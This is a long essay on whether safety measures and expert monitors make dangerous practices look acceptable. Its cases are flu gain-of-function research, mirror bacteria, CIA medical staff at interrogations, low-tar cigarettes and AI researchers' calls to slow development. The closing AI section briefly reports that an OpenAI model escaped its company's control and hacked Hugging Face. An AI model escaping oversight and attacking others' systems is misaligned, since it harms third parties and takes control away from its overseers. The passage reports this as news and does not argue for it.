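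Later that year, Ryan Langlois and his co-authors published something of the kind, a way to engineer flu so that it should not multiply in human lung cells but could still spread between ferrets. Their method uses microRNAs, short strands of RNA with which cells silence genes that have a matching sequence. According to *MicroRNA-Attenuated Virus Vaccines*, human lungs contain a particular microRNA that ferret lungs lack. Langlois and his co-authors gave the virus a matching sequence, so in human lung cells the microRNA should attach to the virus's genetic material and block it. The virus can still multiply in ferrets, so researchers can study how it spreads.

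Mouse lungs also contain this microRNA, so mice could stand in for people. The altered virus made mice less ill than the ordinary version did, but it still spread between ferrets.

The method protects laboratory workers and their neighbours against an accident, but it did not settle the dispute, partly because many critics were also worried about misuse. An experiment with the safer virus might still show which changes help flu spread between mammals, and someone else could then make those changes without the safeguard. Flu also mutates quickly, and a virus that lost the inserted sequence would grow better in human lungs, so natural selection would favour it in an infected person. The safeguard was tested only in cells and animals, because trying to infect people would be unethical.

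The method also did not show that the experiments were worth doing. Someone who thought the experiments had little use had no more reason to support a safer version of them.

### Stop the experiments or replace them?

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories admitted to several accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed colleagues to live anthrax, and had shipped another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That July the Cambridge Working Group, whose members included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called on scientists to curtail creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits.

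Later that year Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, of Johns Hopkins University, published a risk estimate based on records of infections in high-security laboratories. They put the chance that work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 percent per laboratory per year. Because a pandemic could kill many millions of people, they calculated an expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory per year, and possibly more than a million.

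Fouchier replied that these figures ignored the precautions in his laboratory, such as extra physical barriers and vaccinating staff. He estimated that work like his would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of several million. Better safety equipment was unlikely to resolve the disagreement, since the two sides disagreed about how much the existing equipment reduced the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the general record of accidents, which includes unforeseen mistakes, while Fouchier multiplied the chances that each of his precautions would fail.

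Lipsitch also wanted scientists to replace the experiments. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) summarises his argument with Alison Galvani that scientists should use a less dangerous experiment if it can answer the question. Studying a single flu protein, for instance, creates no virus that could escape. A good substitute makes the disputed experiment unnecessary, whereas a built-in safeguard like Langlois's makes it easier to accept. Somebody who wants gain-of-function research stopped can therefore work on substitutes without worrying much about legitimising it.

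Defenders argued that no substitute could show whether a whole virus would spread between living animals. They expected the results to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds, prepare vaccines and limit a pandemic. Critics replied in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017) that these benefits had yet to materialise five years after the ferret papers. That is a fair test of the promises about routine surveillance, but a less fair test of the claim that the knowledge would help in a pandemic, because no H5N1 pandemic had occurred.

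In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make flu or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Ferrets are mammals, so the wording seemed to cover experiments that might have these effects in ferrets, even with a flu virus that human lung cells would block.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects before funding them. Reviewers had to consider whether the laboratory could do the work safely, whether the benefits justified the risk, and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. The last requirement brought part of Lipsitch's argument into the rules. The review system that replaced the pause didn't depend on any technical breakthrough.

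### From review to prohibition in the United States

The COVID-19 pandemic reopened the dispute. In May 2024 the White House required special review for a wider range of studies, partly because of concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, China (University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). This time both sides were fairly satisfied. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus and complained mainly about a lack of openness, and that scientists who had warned against impeding useful virus research were also largely optimistic.

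The rules were due to take effect in May 2025. In an executive order that month, President Trump called for them to be replaced and told agencies to suspend or end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts said that its vague wording could stop studies with little risk and large benefits. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) counts 40 projects that the government paused in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

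The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. The NIH director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The policy bars federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and has a substantial risk of one of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. If it is unclear whether a project falls into that category, a single independent body reviews it before an agency can fund it.

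Under the 2017 system, good precautions counted in a dangerous project's favour, but they have a smaller role in the new policy. Applicants whose work might qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research must submit a "risk mitigation plan" to ensure that no such research takes place. The policy states that the plan isn't a way of getting permission for that research.

It is less clear how this applies to a safeguard inside the organism. A researcher could argue that a flu virus that can't multiply in human lungs wouldn't have serious consequences for society, so the experiment isn't "dangerous" as the policy defines it. A reviewer could answer that the safeguard might fail, or that the results might help somebody make a virus without the safeguard. They would be repeating the argument of 2013, with federal funding at stake.

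Some opponents offer safety work as an alternative to the prohibition. Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), told CIDRAP that the country "should be investing in facilities and training" instead of risking a ban on research into detecting, preventing and treating illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). ASM (2026) argues that the prohibited categories are so broad that the policy will weaken the response to future outbreaks. Supporters of a ban tend to fear that safety work will be used as an argument against it, but in this case the argument hasn't prevented a ban.

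Lipsitch had asked for stricter controls for over a decade, but he had reservations about the ban. He said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

The policy covers only institutions that take federal money, and stopping all privately funded work would require a new law. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. Projects that the NIH paused in 2025 stay paused until it sets its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

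### Scientists who gave up on mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) thought the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away.

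Their article, published in *Science* that December with 38 authors, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. In the worst case, it could spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

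Some of the authors had wanted to build such organisms. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Another author, the geneticist George Church, had promoted the idea in *Regenesis*, his book with Ed Regis. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how Church and Regis presented mirror life as a contained system that wouldn't interact with or affect other life. They had thought of this as a kind of safety feature, rather like the unusual diet of χ1776.

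The same property now looked like the main danger, because nothing eats or fights off a mirror bacterium if it doesn't interact with the rest of life. Curtiss had made his bacterium weaker than its natural relatives, but a mirror bacterium that found enough food might have fewer enemies than any natural one.

These scientists had less to give up than the flu researchers. The most practical use for mirror bacteria would be making mirror proteins, which break down slowly in the body and could make long-lasting drugs. Adamala and colleagues pointed out that chemists can make such molecules in other ways, and they proposed no new restrictions on most of that work. Several signatories wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they were passionate defenders of free research and didn't call for bans lightly. No company was selling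 mirror bacteria and no laboratory depended on them, which probably made it easier for the signatories to make an exception in this case.

### Why containment doesn't lift this halt

At Asilomar, scientists treated containment as the way to resume work. Adamala and colleagues ruled that out from the beginning, saying that nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures". They would change their minds only in response to evidence about how dangerous the organism itself would be.

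They distrusted a mirror version of χ1776 for two reasons. Evolution or human error could defeat its built-in weaknesses, and once a contained mirror bacterium existed, someone could remove the safeguards fairly easily or copy the method without them. Langlois's flu virus also had the second problem.

Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, extend the argument to laboratories. They cite a study that found about 70 cases worldwide between 1975 and 2016 in which people's actions led to exposure to high-risk pathogens. Most were accidents, and the true number is probably higher. Doctors and officials can manage the risk of a rare escape when the pathogen is an ordinary one, but a single escape of mirror bacteria might be irreversible.

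A litre of dense bacterial culture holds roughly a trillion cells, so if one in 100 million survived a spill, as the old NIH standard allowed, there would be about 10,000 survivors. That would hardly matter for a harmless strain of *E. coli*, but 10,000 cells of an organism with no natural enemies could be as bad as a trillion.

Imperiale and Casadevall reach the same conclusion with three questions they devised for gain-of-function research. They ask whether the work addresses an important problem, whether suitable experts have discussed its risks and benefits, and whether scientists can minimise the risk. They think most work on mirror molecules passes. Mirror organisms fail on the first question because there are other ways to make the proteins, and on the third because even a remote chance of a catastrophic escape is too high. They also see an advantage in the mirror-life debate over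 the flu dispute, which began only after scientists had made the viruses.

Not everyone accepts the warning as it stands. The American Association of Immunologists (2025) reported that one immunologist, Dr Perrin, found too little in it about how the immune system might respond and how many existing drugs might help. Imperiale and Casadevall note that animals can make antibodies against some bacterial molecules built from mirror amino acids, so the immune system wouldn't be completely defenceless. They also raise the possibility that undiscovered mirror microbes already live on Earth, though they have no evidence of this. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that discussion has concentrated on the dangers and neglected the opportunities.

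### Would research on defences bring mirror life closer?

If a ban on mirror bacteria fails, people will want drugs, detectors and resistant crops. Adamala and colleagues suggested research on these defences, but only if it produced no mirror bacteria and none of the key components needed to build them. They also wanted the research to be open and international, since a secret defence programme would look much like a secret programme to make the bacteria.

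Because of mirror symmetry, scientists can learn how a mirror bacterium would cope with ordinary food by giving mirror food to an ordinary bacterium. Cooper and Sweere recommend experiments like this because they reveal something about the danger without creating it. Researchers can also use computer simulations. *Computational Perspectives on Amoxicillin and Staphylococcus Aureus in Mirror Life* modeled a common antibiotic against mirror versions of its bacterial targets and found that the targets resisted it. A single simulation is weak evidence about treatment, but it carries no biological risk.

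Kourilsky's puzzle still applies to mirror life. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* cites the notes of a British government meeting of experts, which record that many of the risks will remain unclear unless mirror life comes into being. The article describes a way to detect it, which would be useful only if prevention had failed. In 1975 scientists responded to uncertainty by running contained experiments, but supporters of the ban on mirror life would rather accept the uncertainty than have anyone create it.

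Defences could also weaken the ban by making mirror bacteria seem manageable. That would do more harm here than in many other cases, because a ban still has a good chance of working. Cooper and Sweere give reasons to expect otherwise. Some existing antibiotics would probably still act on mirror bacteria, but antibiotics usually need help from the patient's immune system. They call environmental control close to hopeless, because nobody could treat the world's soil and oceans. Sweere isn't a neutral judge, since she works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which some of the scientists behind the original warning set up, but someone hoping to win acceptance for mirror bacteria would be unlikely to describe the defences this way.

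The harder dispute is about useful research on mirror molecules that is unrelated to defence. Natural ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, can't make mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome might make them in quantity, which would help drug developers and remove one of the reasons for wanting mirror bacteria. But mirror bacteria would need mirror ribosomes too, so developing the ribosomes would also make the bacteria easier to build.

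In September 2025, the chemist Ting Zhu, who works on mirror enzymes, asked in the title of a *Nature* article whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. Rogue Scholar's *Mirror Life* (2025) pointed readers to his article before meetings in Manchester and at the US National Academies, where scientists were to discuss where to draw red lines. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that Japanese researchers also held a symposium on regulation that September.

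Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations of Adamala and colleagues in September 2025, and the American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies can't fund it. But Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against such research, and that scientists disagreed about whether it was too early for a ban. Supporters of a ban argue in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint isn't enough, because it will be hard to stop a determined person from using the technology once it exists. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders refuse to fund high-risk mirror biology and require every applicant to explain how their project would avoid mirror life.

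## Does the presence of safety experts make a practice look acceptable?

Some critics of safety work worry that people may accept a practice because experts are watching over it, whether or not the experts make it any safer. This worry differs from the disputes over bomblets and flu viruses, where the two sides could at least argue about whether a safety measure worked.

The presence of safety experts may reassure the public, attract staff who would otherwise refuse to take part, and ease the consciences of people already involved. It may also protect the people in charge by giving lawyers a reason to find the practice lawful. The best evidence concerns this legal effect, because American government lawyers once wrote down their reasoning in detail and the government later released it.

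### Doctors as a reason the methods were lawful

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected members of al-Qaeda in secret prisons. It interrogated some of them with methods that included slaps, days of sleep deprivation and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a strapped-down man's covered face so that he can't breathe. American law defines the crime of torture as an act specifically intended to cause severe physical or mental pain or suffering. The CIA asked the Justice Department whether its methods fitted that definition. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A to Certain Techniques*, a memo dated 10 May 2005, that they didn't, though it found waterboarding and sleep deprivation harder to judge than the rest.

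Medical staff mattered to the lawyers' argument because the crime requires that severe pain be "intended". The lawyers reasoned that somebody doesn't have this intent if they act in good faith after a reasonable investigation has shown that severe pain is unlikely. The CIA's doctors and psychologists in effect supplied that investigation. They examined each prisoner beforehand, and interrogators could use a method only if these staff confirmed that they didn't expect it to cause severe pain or suffering. They then monitored the interrogation and could stop it. The lawyers called their involvement "particularly noteworthy for purposes of our analysis".

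One method the memo covered was "water dousing," in which interrogators could soak a prisoner with water as cold as 41°F (5°C) for up to two-thirds of the time in which total immersion might cause hypothermia. The lawyers relied on the medical office's advice that this wouldn't cause severe pain. They added that lasting mental harm was even less likely because psychologists would be watching. They knew that torturers have sometimes used doctors to keep a victim alive and conscious for longer, but they were satisfied that the CIA's doctors had the opposite job.

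The CIA's *Summary and Reflections of Chief of Medical Services on OMS Participation* (2018), which the agency's medical chief wrote in 2007, describes Justice's "extraordinary reliance" on the medical office as new in 2005. When Justice first approved the methods in 2002, nobody had consulted the office about their risks. The CIA's inspector general criticized this, among other things, in 2004. In the 2005 memo, the lawyers answered that medical staff now helped design the safeguards, and they called this a significant difference from the earlier practice.

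The lawyers gave the 2002 approval on the assumption that a medical expert would be present, but without the medical office's advice on the risks. Once critics had shown that the programme was careless, that advice became valuable, because the lawyers could then say that the carelessness was over.

The medical chief found this uncomfortable. The Justice Department's lawyers seemed to think the medical office ran the programme. When the chief objected, they conceded that they had overemphasised the office's role but said its presence was critical to their conclusions. The chief worried about a shift from calling the programme acceptable partly because doctors were involved to calling it acceptable because the doctors said it was.

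The legal approval also weakened a ban. In *OLC Memo*, a further memo dated 30 May, Bradbury (2005) concluded that the methods were consistent with American obligations under Article 16 of the UN Convention Against Torture, which covers cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. That December, Congress banned such treatment by large margins. According to the CIA medical chief, the law had less effect than people expected because the Justice Department had already ruled that the methods didn't reach the threshold. The CIA suspended the methods for a time, then in 2007 got approval for a shorter list that included sleep deprivation but not waterboarding.

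### The psychologists' task force

Psychologists also advised military interrogators at Guantánamo Bay. As reports of abuse spread, some military psychologists worried that their profession would declare this work unethical. In 2005 the profession's main US body, the American Psychological Association (APA), set up a task force on the question and gave most of the seats to people from the Defense Department. The task force met for three days in June and produced twelve guidelines, which the APA's board adopted less than a week later under an emergency procedure.

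The guidelines allowed psychologists to advise on interrogations, and their supporters defended this as a protection for prisoners. People with complete power over someone tend to use more and more force unless somebody stops them, which is called behavioural drift. The American military runs schools where soldiers practise resisting interrogation, and psychologists there watch for drift in the instructors who play the captors. Supporters said psychologists could do the same in real interrogations. The task force wrote that psychologists were "in a unique position" to help keep interrogations "safe and ethical for all participants".

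In late 2014 the APA hired a law firm to investigate how the guidelines had come about. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) reported the findings in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, drawing on interviews with 148 people and the APA's own emails. They found that APA officials, chiefly the ethics director, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines no stricter than the department's existing rules. The APA officials mainly wanted to win favour with the department, which had done a great deal for the profession, but they also wanted good publicity and more work for psychologists. The investigators found no evidence that the APA officials knew of the CIA's programme, but concluded that they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided learning more.

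An early draft of one paragraph told psychologists not to advise on techniques that would cause psychological distress, except for a legitimate purpose such as preventing violence. Several Defense Department members thought even this was too strict. One of them, an Army psychologist, wrote a replacement that only asked psychologists to be "mindful" that the prisoner might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful. Members who wanted clear limits accepted the final text partly because the ethics director promised a casebook of examples within six months, but the casebook never appeared.

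Hoffman and colleagues called the safety-monitor argument "either naïve or intentionally disingenuous". The guidelines gave psychologists a second job, helping to make interrogations effective. A psychologist who is helping an interrogator get information, and will probably work with him again next week, is under pressure not to interrupt him. She also has no clear rule to cite when she thinks he has gone too far, so whether she steps in may depend on how confident she is. If safety had been the only reason for having psychologists in the room, the task force could have restricted them to monitoring. Neither the APA nor the department wanted that, because it would have ended the psychologists' advisory work.

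Some critics suspected the APA of trying to supply the experts that the Justice Department's legal reasoning required, but Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence of this. The legal justification and the professional approval seem to have developed separately, though each made the other more useful.

The APA accepted the findings, which Susan McDaniel, a member of the committee that oversaw the review, called "deeply disturbing" (Social Science Space, 2015). It then prohibited psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. Military psychologists in APA Division 19 collected their responses to the review on a page titled *Hoffman Report*, which also mentions a meeting that November about how the review and the ban would affect students' careers.

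The American Medical Association had rejected the monitoring role nine years earlier, in 2006. It told physicians not to monitor interrogations even if they intended to intervene, because doing so would undermine their role as healers. For someone who opposes the interrogations altogether, that rule has an advantage over a list of forbidden techniques because officials can't use doctors' presence to make the interrogations look acceptable, but it also means that nobody with medical training is there to object.

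### Did the monitors stop abuse?

The Office of Legal Counsel noted that medical staff had stopped the use of techniques on certain prisoners and had refused to clear others for some or all techniques. In August 2004 the Justice Department gave permission to waterboard the prisoner Janat Gul on up to 15 days, for up to 20 minutes a day. The medical office objected, and it and the programme's managers cut the limits to 5 days and 12 minutes a day. The interrogators never asked to use the waterboard on Gul. The medical chief thought the doctor on site would probably have forbidden it, because Gul's weight and thick neck would have made it hard to save him if his airway had closed.

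The treatment of Khalid Shaykh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, is harder to count as a success. In March 2003, with a doctor present, interrogators waterboarded him in five sessions over 24 hours, pouring water on him more than 80 times. The medical chief complained to the programme's managers that this was excessive and pointless. The managers suggested relying less on the waterboard, and its use became less intense, but interrogators poured water on him about 90 more times over the following week.

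Meanwhile, the doctor measured the prisoner's blood oxygen and made the interrogators alternate water with saline, because swallowing too much plain water can be dangerous. These precautions may have prevented a death, but they also removed medical reasons for stopping.

A monitor's judgement can also restart an interrogation. In 2007 a prisoner reported hallucinations after being kept awake and standing for just over 100 hours. Staff let him sleep for 16 hours, but he said he was still seeing things. He was given a psychological examination and judged to be faking, and interrogators resumed the sleep deprivation up to the permitted limit.

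The CIA medical chief wrote that the presence of medical staff "unquestionably moderated interrogations". The programme's history gives this some support, since the limits on waterboarding became stricter after the medical office got involved. But nobody can compare these interrogations with similar ones that had no medical staff, and the chief was defending the office's own record. The NZ Herald reported that government lawyers described the chief's document as a draft and one officer's impressions. The Red Cross, which interviewed fourteen of the prisoners, concluded that the medical staff's main purpose was to serve the interrogation and not the patient.

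Both views may be right, since a doctor can make each session less dangerous and also help the sessions continue. But outsiders got a badly one-sided picture of the doctors. The medical office privately came to regard the waterboarding of Mohammed and an earlier prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, as "little more than an amateurish experiment". PBS's *CIA medics monitored brutal interrogation tactics* describes a 2014 Senate report that drew on medical staff's emails and memos to colleagues and superiors. The public learned of these opinions years after officials had begun to cite the staff's presence as a safeguard.

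### Recruits and consciences

There is much less evidence for the other two effects on insiders. The CIA medical chief wrote that taking part was voluntary and that staff could withdraw without penalty. Most of those who joined did so because the Justice Department had ruled in 2002 that the methods were legal, and because they trusted and respected colleagues who were already involved. This kind of recruitment can become what Glover called a spiral.

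By 2005, the lawyers and the medical staff were reassuring each other, so each group could think that the other had settled the difficult question. The lawyers relied on the medical staff when they concluded that the methods were safe enough to be legal, and the staff relied on the lawyers when they concluded that the work was legal enough to be ethical.

Hoffman and colleagues add that some Defense Department officials pressed the APA to end the uncertainty by declaring psychologists' participation ethical. These officials evidently thought that professional approval mattered to the people doing the work. But neither source has data on how many people would have refused without it, or on how anyone's conscience changed. Both rely mainly on what participants said about their motives, often years later and with reputations to protect.

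Withdrawal by medical staff might have been powerful because the legal opinions assumed that they would be present. Interrogators couldn't have relied on those opinions if everyone qualified had refused. The medical chief feared that activists would try to end the programme "by denying it its medical support", for instance by attacking doctors' licences. A complaint against the licence of the head of the Guantánamo hospital failed in 2005, when California's medical board declined to act against a military doctor whom the military hadn't disciplined.

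### Cigarettes that passed the test

Officials also used the doctors to reassure the public. In July 2007 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, said on television that he had talked to the doctors who monitored the CIA's interrogations, and that the techniques worked "all under medical supervision". A spokesman later corrected him, saying the doctors monitored the interrogations but didn't supervise them. It is not known whether viewers felt reassured.

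The history of cigarettes provides better evidence about the public, although the reassurance came from a safety feature and an official measurement rather than the presence of a safety monitor. In the 1950s, researchers found that smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer. Many people quit, but most smokers were addicted and couldn't or wouldn't. Health authorities reasoned that lower-tar cigarettes would cause less cancer in these smokers, and recommended that companies make them. Companies added filters and changed the tobacco and the paper. Over about fifty years, the tar in an average American cigarette, as measured by a standard smoking machine, fell by more than 60 percent.

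The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) concluded that the risk of disease from smoking hadn't fallen with cigarettes' machine-measured tar yields. Smokers wanted the same amount of nicotine as before, so they took bigger or faster puffs, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes. Because smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, they got the same amount of tar too. This risk compensation was unusually complete. Among smokers in the general population, a brand's measured nicotine yield had little or no relation to the amount of nicotine that reached the blood.

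Companies designed cigarettes to give low readings in the machine but much higher doses to a person, because smokers had abandoned brands that really delivered less nicotine. Some had ventilation holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but a smoker's lips or fingers easily covered them. As in Norway's trials of cluster bomblets on hard gravel, the product did well under conditions that its users didn't reproduce.

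Many smokers chose low-tar brands as an alternative to quitting, which the National Cancer Institute called an urgent public health issue. This is good evidence that a safety measure can reassure people into continuing something dangerous. It doesn't show how many would have quit if low-tar brands hadn't existed, and some would probably have kept smoking their old brands.

The reassurance did so much harm because it was false. If the new cigarettes had cut the risk of each cigarette by 60 percent, people would have had to smoke two and a half times as many to cancel the benefit, which would have far outweighed the harm from a few smokers delaying quitting. But the true reduction was close to zero, so every smoker who switched instead of quitting lost years of life. The health authorities were sincere, but they endorsed a goal before anyone had tested it in people, and they let the companies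 decide how to reach it.

### Does news of reform weaken support for abolition?

Campaigners against animal farming have argued for years over whether better conditions make abolition less likely. *Animal welfare certified meat is not a stepping stone* sets out both sides. Abolitionists fear that people will go on eating meat that is only slightly better for animals. Shoppers may treat buying it as a good deed that excuses them from doing more, which psychologists call moral balancing. Reformers reply that abolition isn't politically possible yet, and that each reform builds concern for animals and momentum for the next.

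Faunalytics' *What Messaging Makes People Oppose Animal Farming?* reports an experiment that tested part of this dispute. Researchers assigned 1,520 American adults to read one of three articles: one about companies' promises to stop using eggs from caged hens, one about the cages that farms use now, and one on an unrelated subject. The researchers, who had registered their plan in advance, then measured how strongly the readers opposed animal farming.

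| Comparison | Difference in opposition to animal farming (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Current cages against unrelated article | 0.17 higher | Yes |
| Reforms against unrelated article | 0.10 higher | No |
| Reforms against current cages | 0.07 lower | No |

Reading about reforms didn't measurably reduce opposition to farming. If anything, these readers were slightly more opposed than people who had read nothing about animals. The last row gives a little support to the abolitionists' fear, since an article about reform may raise opposition less than one that simply describes the cages. But with about 500 people in each group, a difference had to reach roughly 0.12 standard deviations to count as significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

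An earlier experiment, Caldwell's in 2016, also gave reformers some encouragement. People who read about welfare reforms were more likely to say they intended to eat fewer animal products than people who read control articles. But stating an intention takes little commitment, and so does telling a pollster that you support abolition. Earlier surveys had found that around 40 percent of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses. When Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* gave 700 Americans arguments on both sides first, only 7.9 percent supported one. If so much apparent support disappears when people think about the question, a small shift on an attitude scale is weak evidence of how they would vote.

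Climate researchers have a similar worry about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. People who hear about it may see less need to cut emissions, an effect economists call moral hazard. Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz tested this in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), an experiment with more than 650 people. Participants who had learned about the particles did more to cut emissions than those who hadn't. The data suggested that the idea had alarmed the participants who learned about it.

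The experiment on dimming the sun is a poor test of whether a remedy reassures people, because the remedy itself is frightening, unlike cage-free eggs. It does show that hearing about a technical remedy can draw people's attention to the problem. Neither experiment tested what governments or companies do when they can use a remedy as an excuse to delay.

### What made legitimation strong

These null results don't conflict much with the cigarette and interrogation cases. Each experiment measured what ordinary people thought or did soon after learning about a reform or remedy. The smokers who saw low tar figures, by contrast, smoked every day and badly wanted to keep smoking, and the CIA's lawyers had a client who wanted permission. In both cases somebody was looking for a reason to continue, and the safety work provided one that they couldn't easily check.

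The timing of the experts' work also mattered. The CIA's medical staff cleared each prisoner before the interrogation, so the lawyers could cite an expert who expected no severe harm. An inspector who reports afterwards can only describe what happened, which may be embarrassing. King and his colleagues counted unexploded bomblets in Lebanon after the war, and their figures helped defeat the claim that the bomblets were safe.

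The medical staff also reported only within the CIA. Their presence helped the agency's lawyers and eventually its public defenders, while their doubts stayed secret. Ray Kidder had comparable expertise in nuclear weapons, but he reported to Congress, and opponents of testing could use his findings. An expert on ethics told Hoffman and colleagues that an independent psychologist outside the chain of command would have been more likely to restrain interrogators. The agency would also have taken a greater risk by citing such a psychologist, since she might have disagreed in public.

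Safety experts can ask for better terms, such as the right to publish or a role limited to monitoring. But the organisation running the practice usually decides which experts to let in, and it has good reason to prefer those who approve things in advance and report only to it.

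## Why do AI researchers who want a halt work at AI companies?

The CIA's doctors kept their doubts inside the agency, so the public knew only that doctors were present. By contrast, some researchers at AI companies say publicly that the technology their employers are building could kill everyone and that a sensible world would stop it, but they stay in their jobs.

AI researchers who want a halt work at AI companies mainly because they think the companies will build the technology with or without them, and that it will be less dangerous if worried people are involved. This reason justifies some jobs much better than others. It also doesn't settle whether these researchers should at least tell the public that they would prefer a halt. Many of their colleagues don't want a halt, though, and have asked for something milder.

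### What insiders have asked for

Four public calls are easy to confuse:

| Call | What it asks for | Would it halt development? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Yes, for superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | American support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development | No |
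| Dario Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower AI development | No |
| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | Laws on risk assessment and outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a short wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Only where the government blocks training or the wait applies |

The October statement came mostly from outside the companies. By the organisers' count, only fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. They didn't object to AI in general, and Hardin wrote that AI tools could help solve pressing problems.

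The July letter came from people inside AI companies. The week before, an OpenAI model had escaped the company's control and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The signatories wrote that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they didn't call for a stop or a pause.

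People with very different views signed the letter, so a signature is poor evidence that somebody wants a ban. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. His colleague Vie McCoy opposes stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who works in operations at Anthropic, called trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet.

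The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reported that the employees' letter had 1,224 signatures the day after it came out. He also quoted a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, but it did not commit either company to slow its training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a member of the New York State Assembly who warned that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

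Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, thought the letter was too soft. Its first sentence says that AI could create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares replied that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, it would close immediately. Thezvi would also have preferred stronger wording, but thought fewer people would have signed.

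Amodei signed the July letter and asked for more in his two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed laws that would put outside evaluators inside the companies and make them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. One of his worries is that governments can't keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

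Someone who wants a ban has good reason to support the July letter too, because enforcing a ban would take many of the same tools. Carlsmith is a better example than Amodei of someone who wants a halt but works at an AI company, because Amodei supports the tools but opposes a general pause.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

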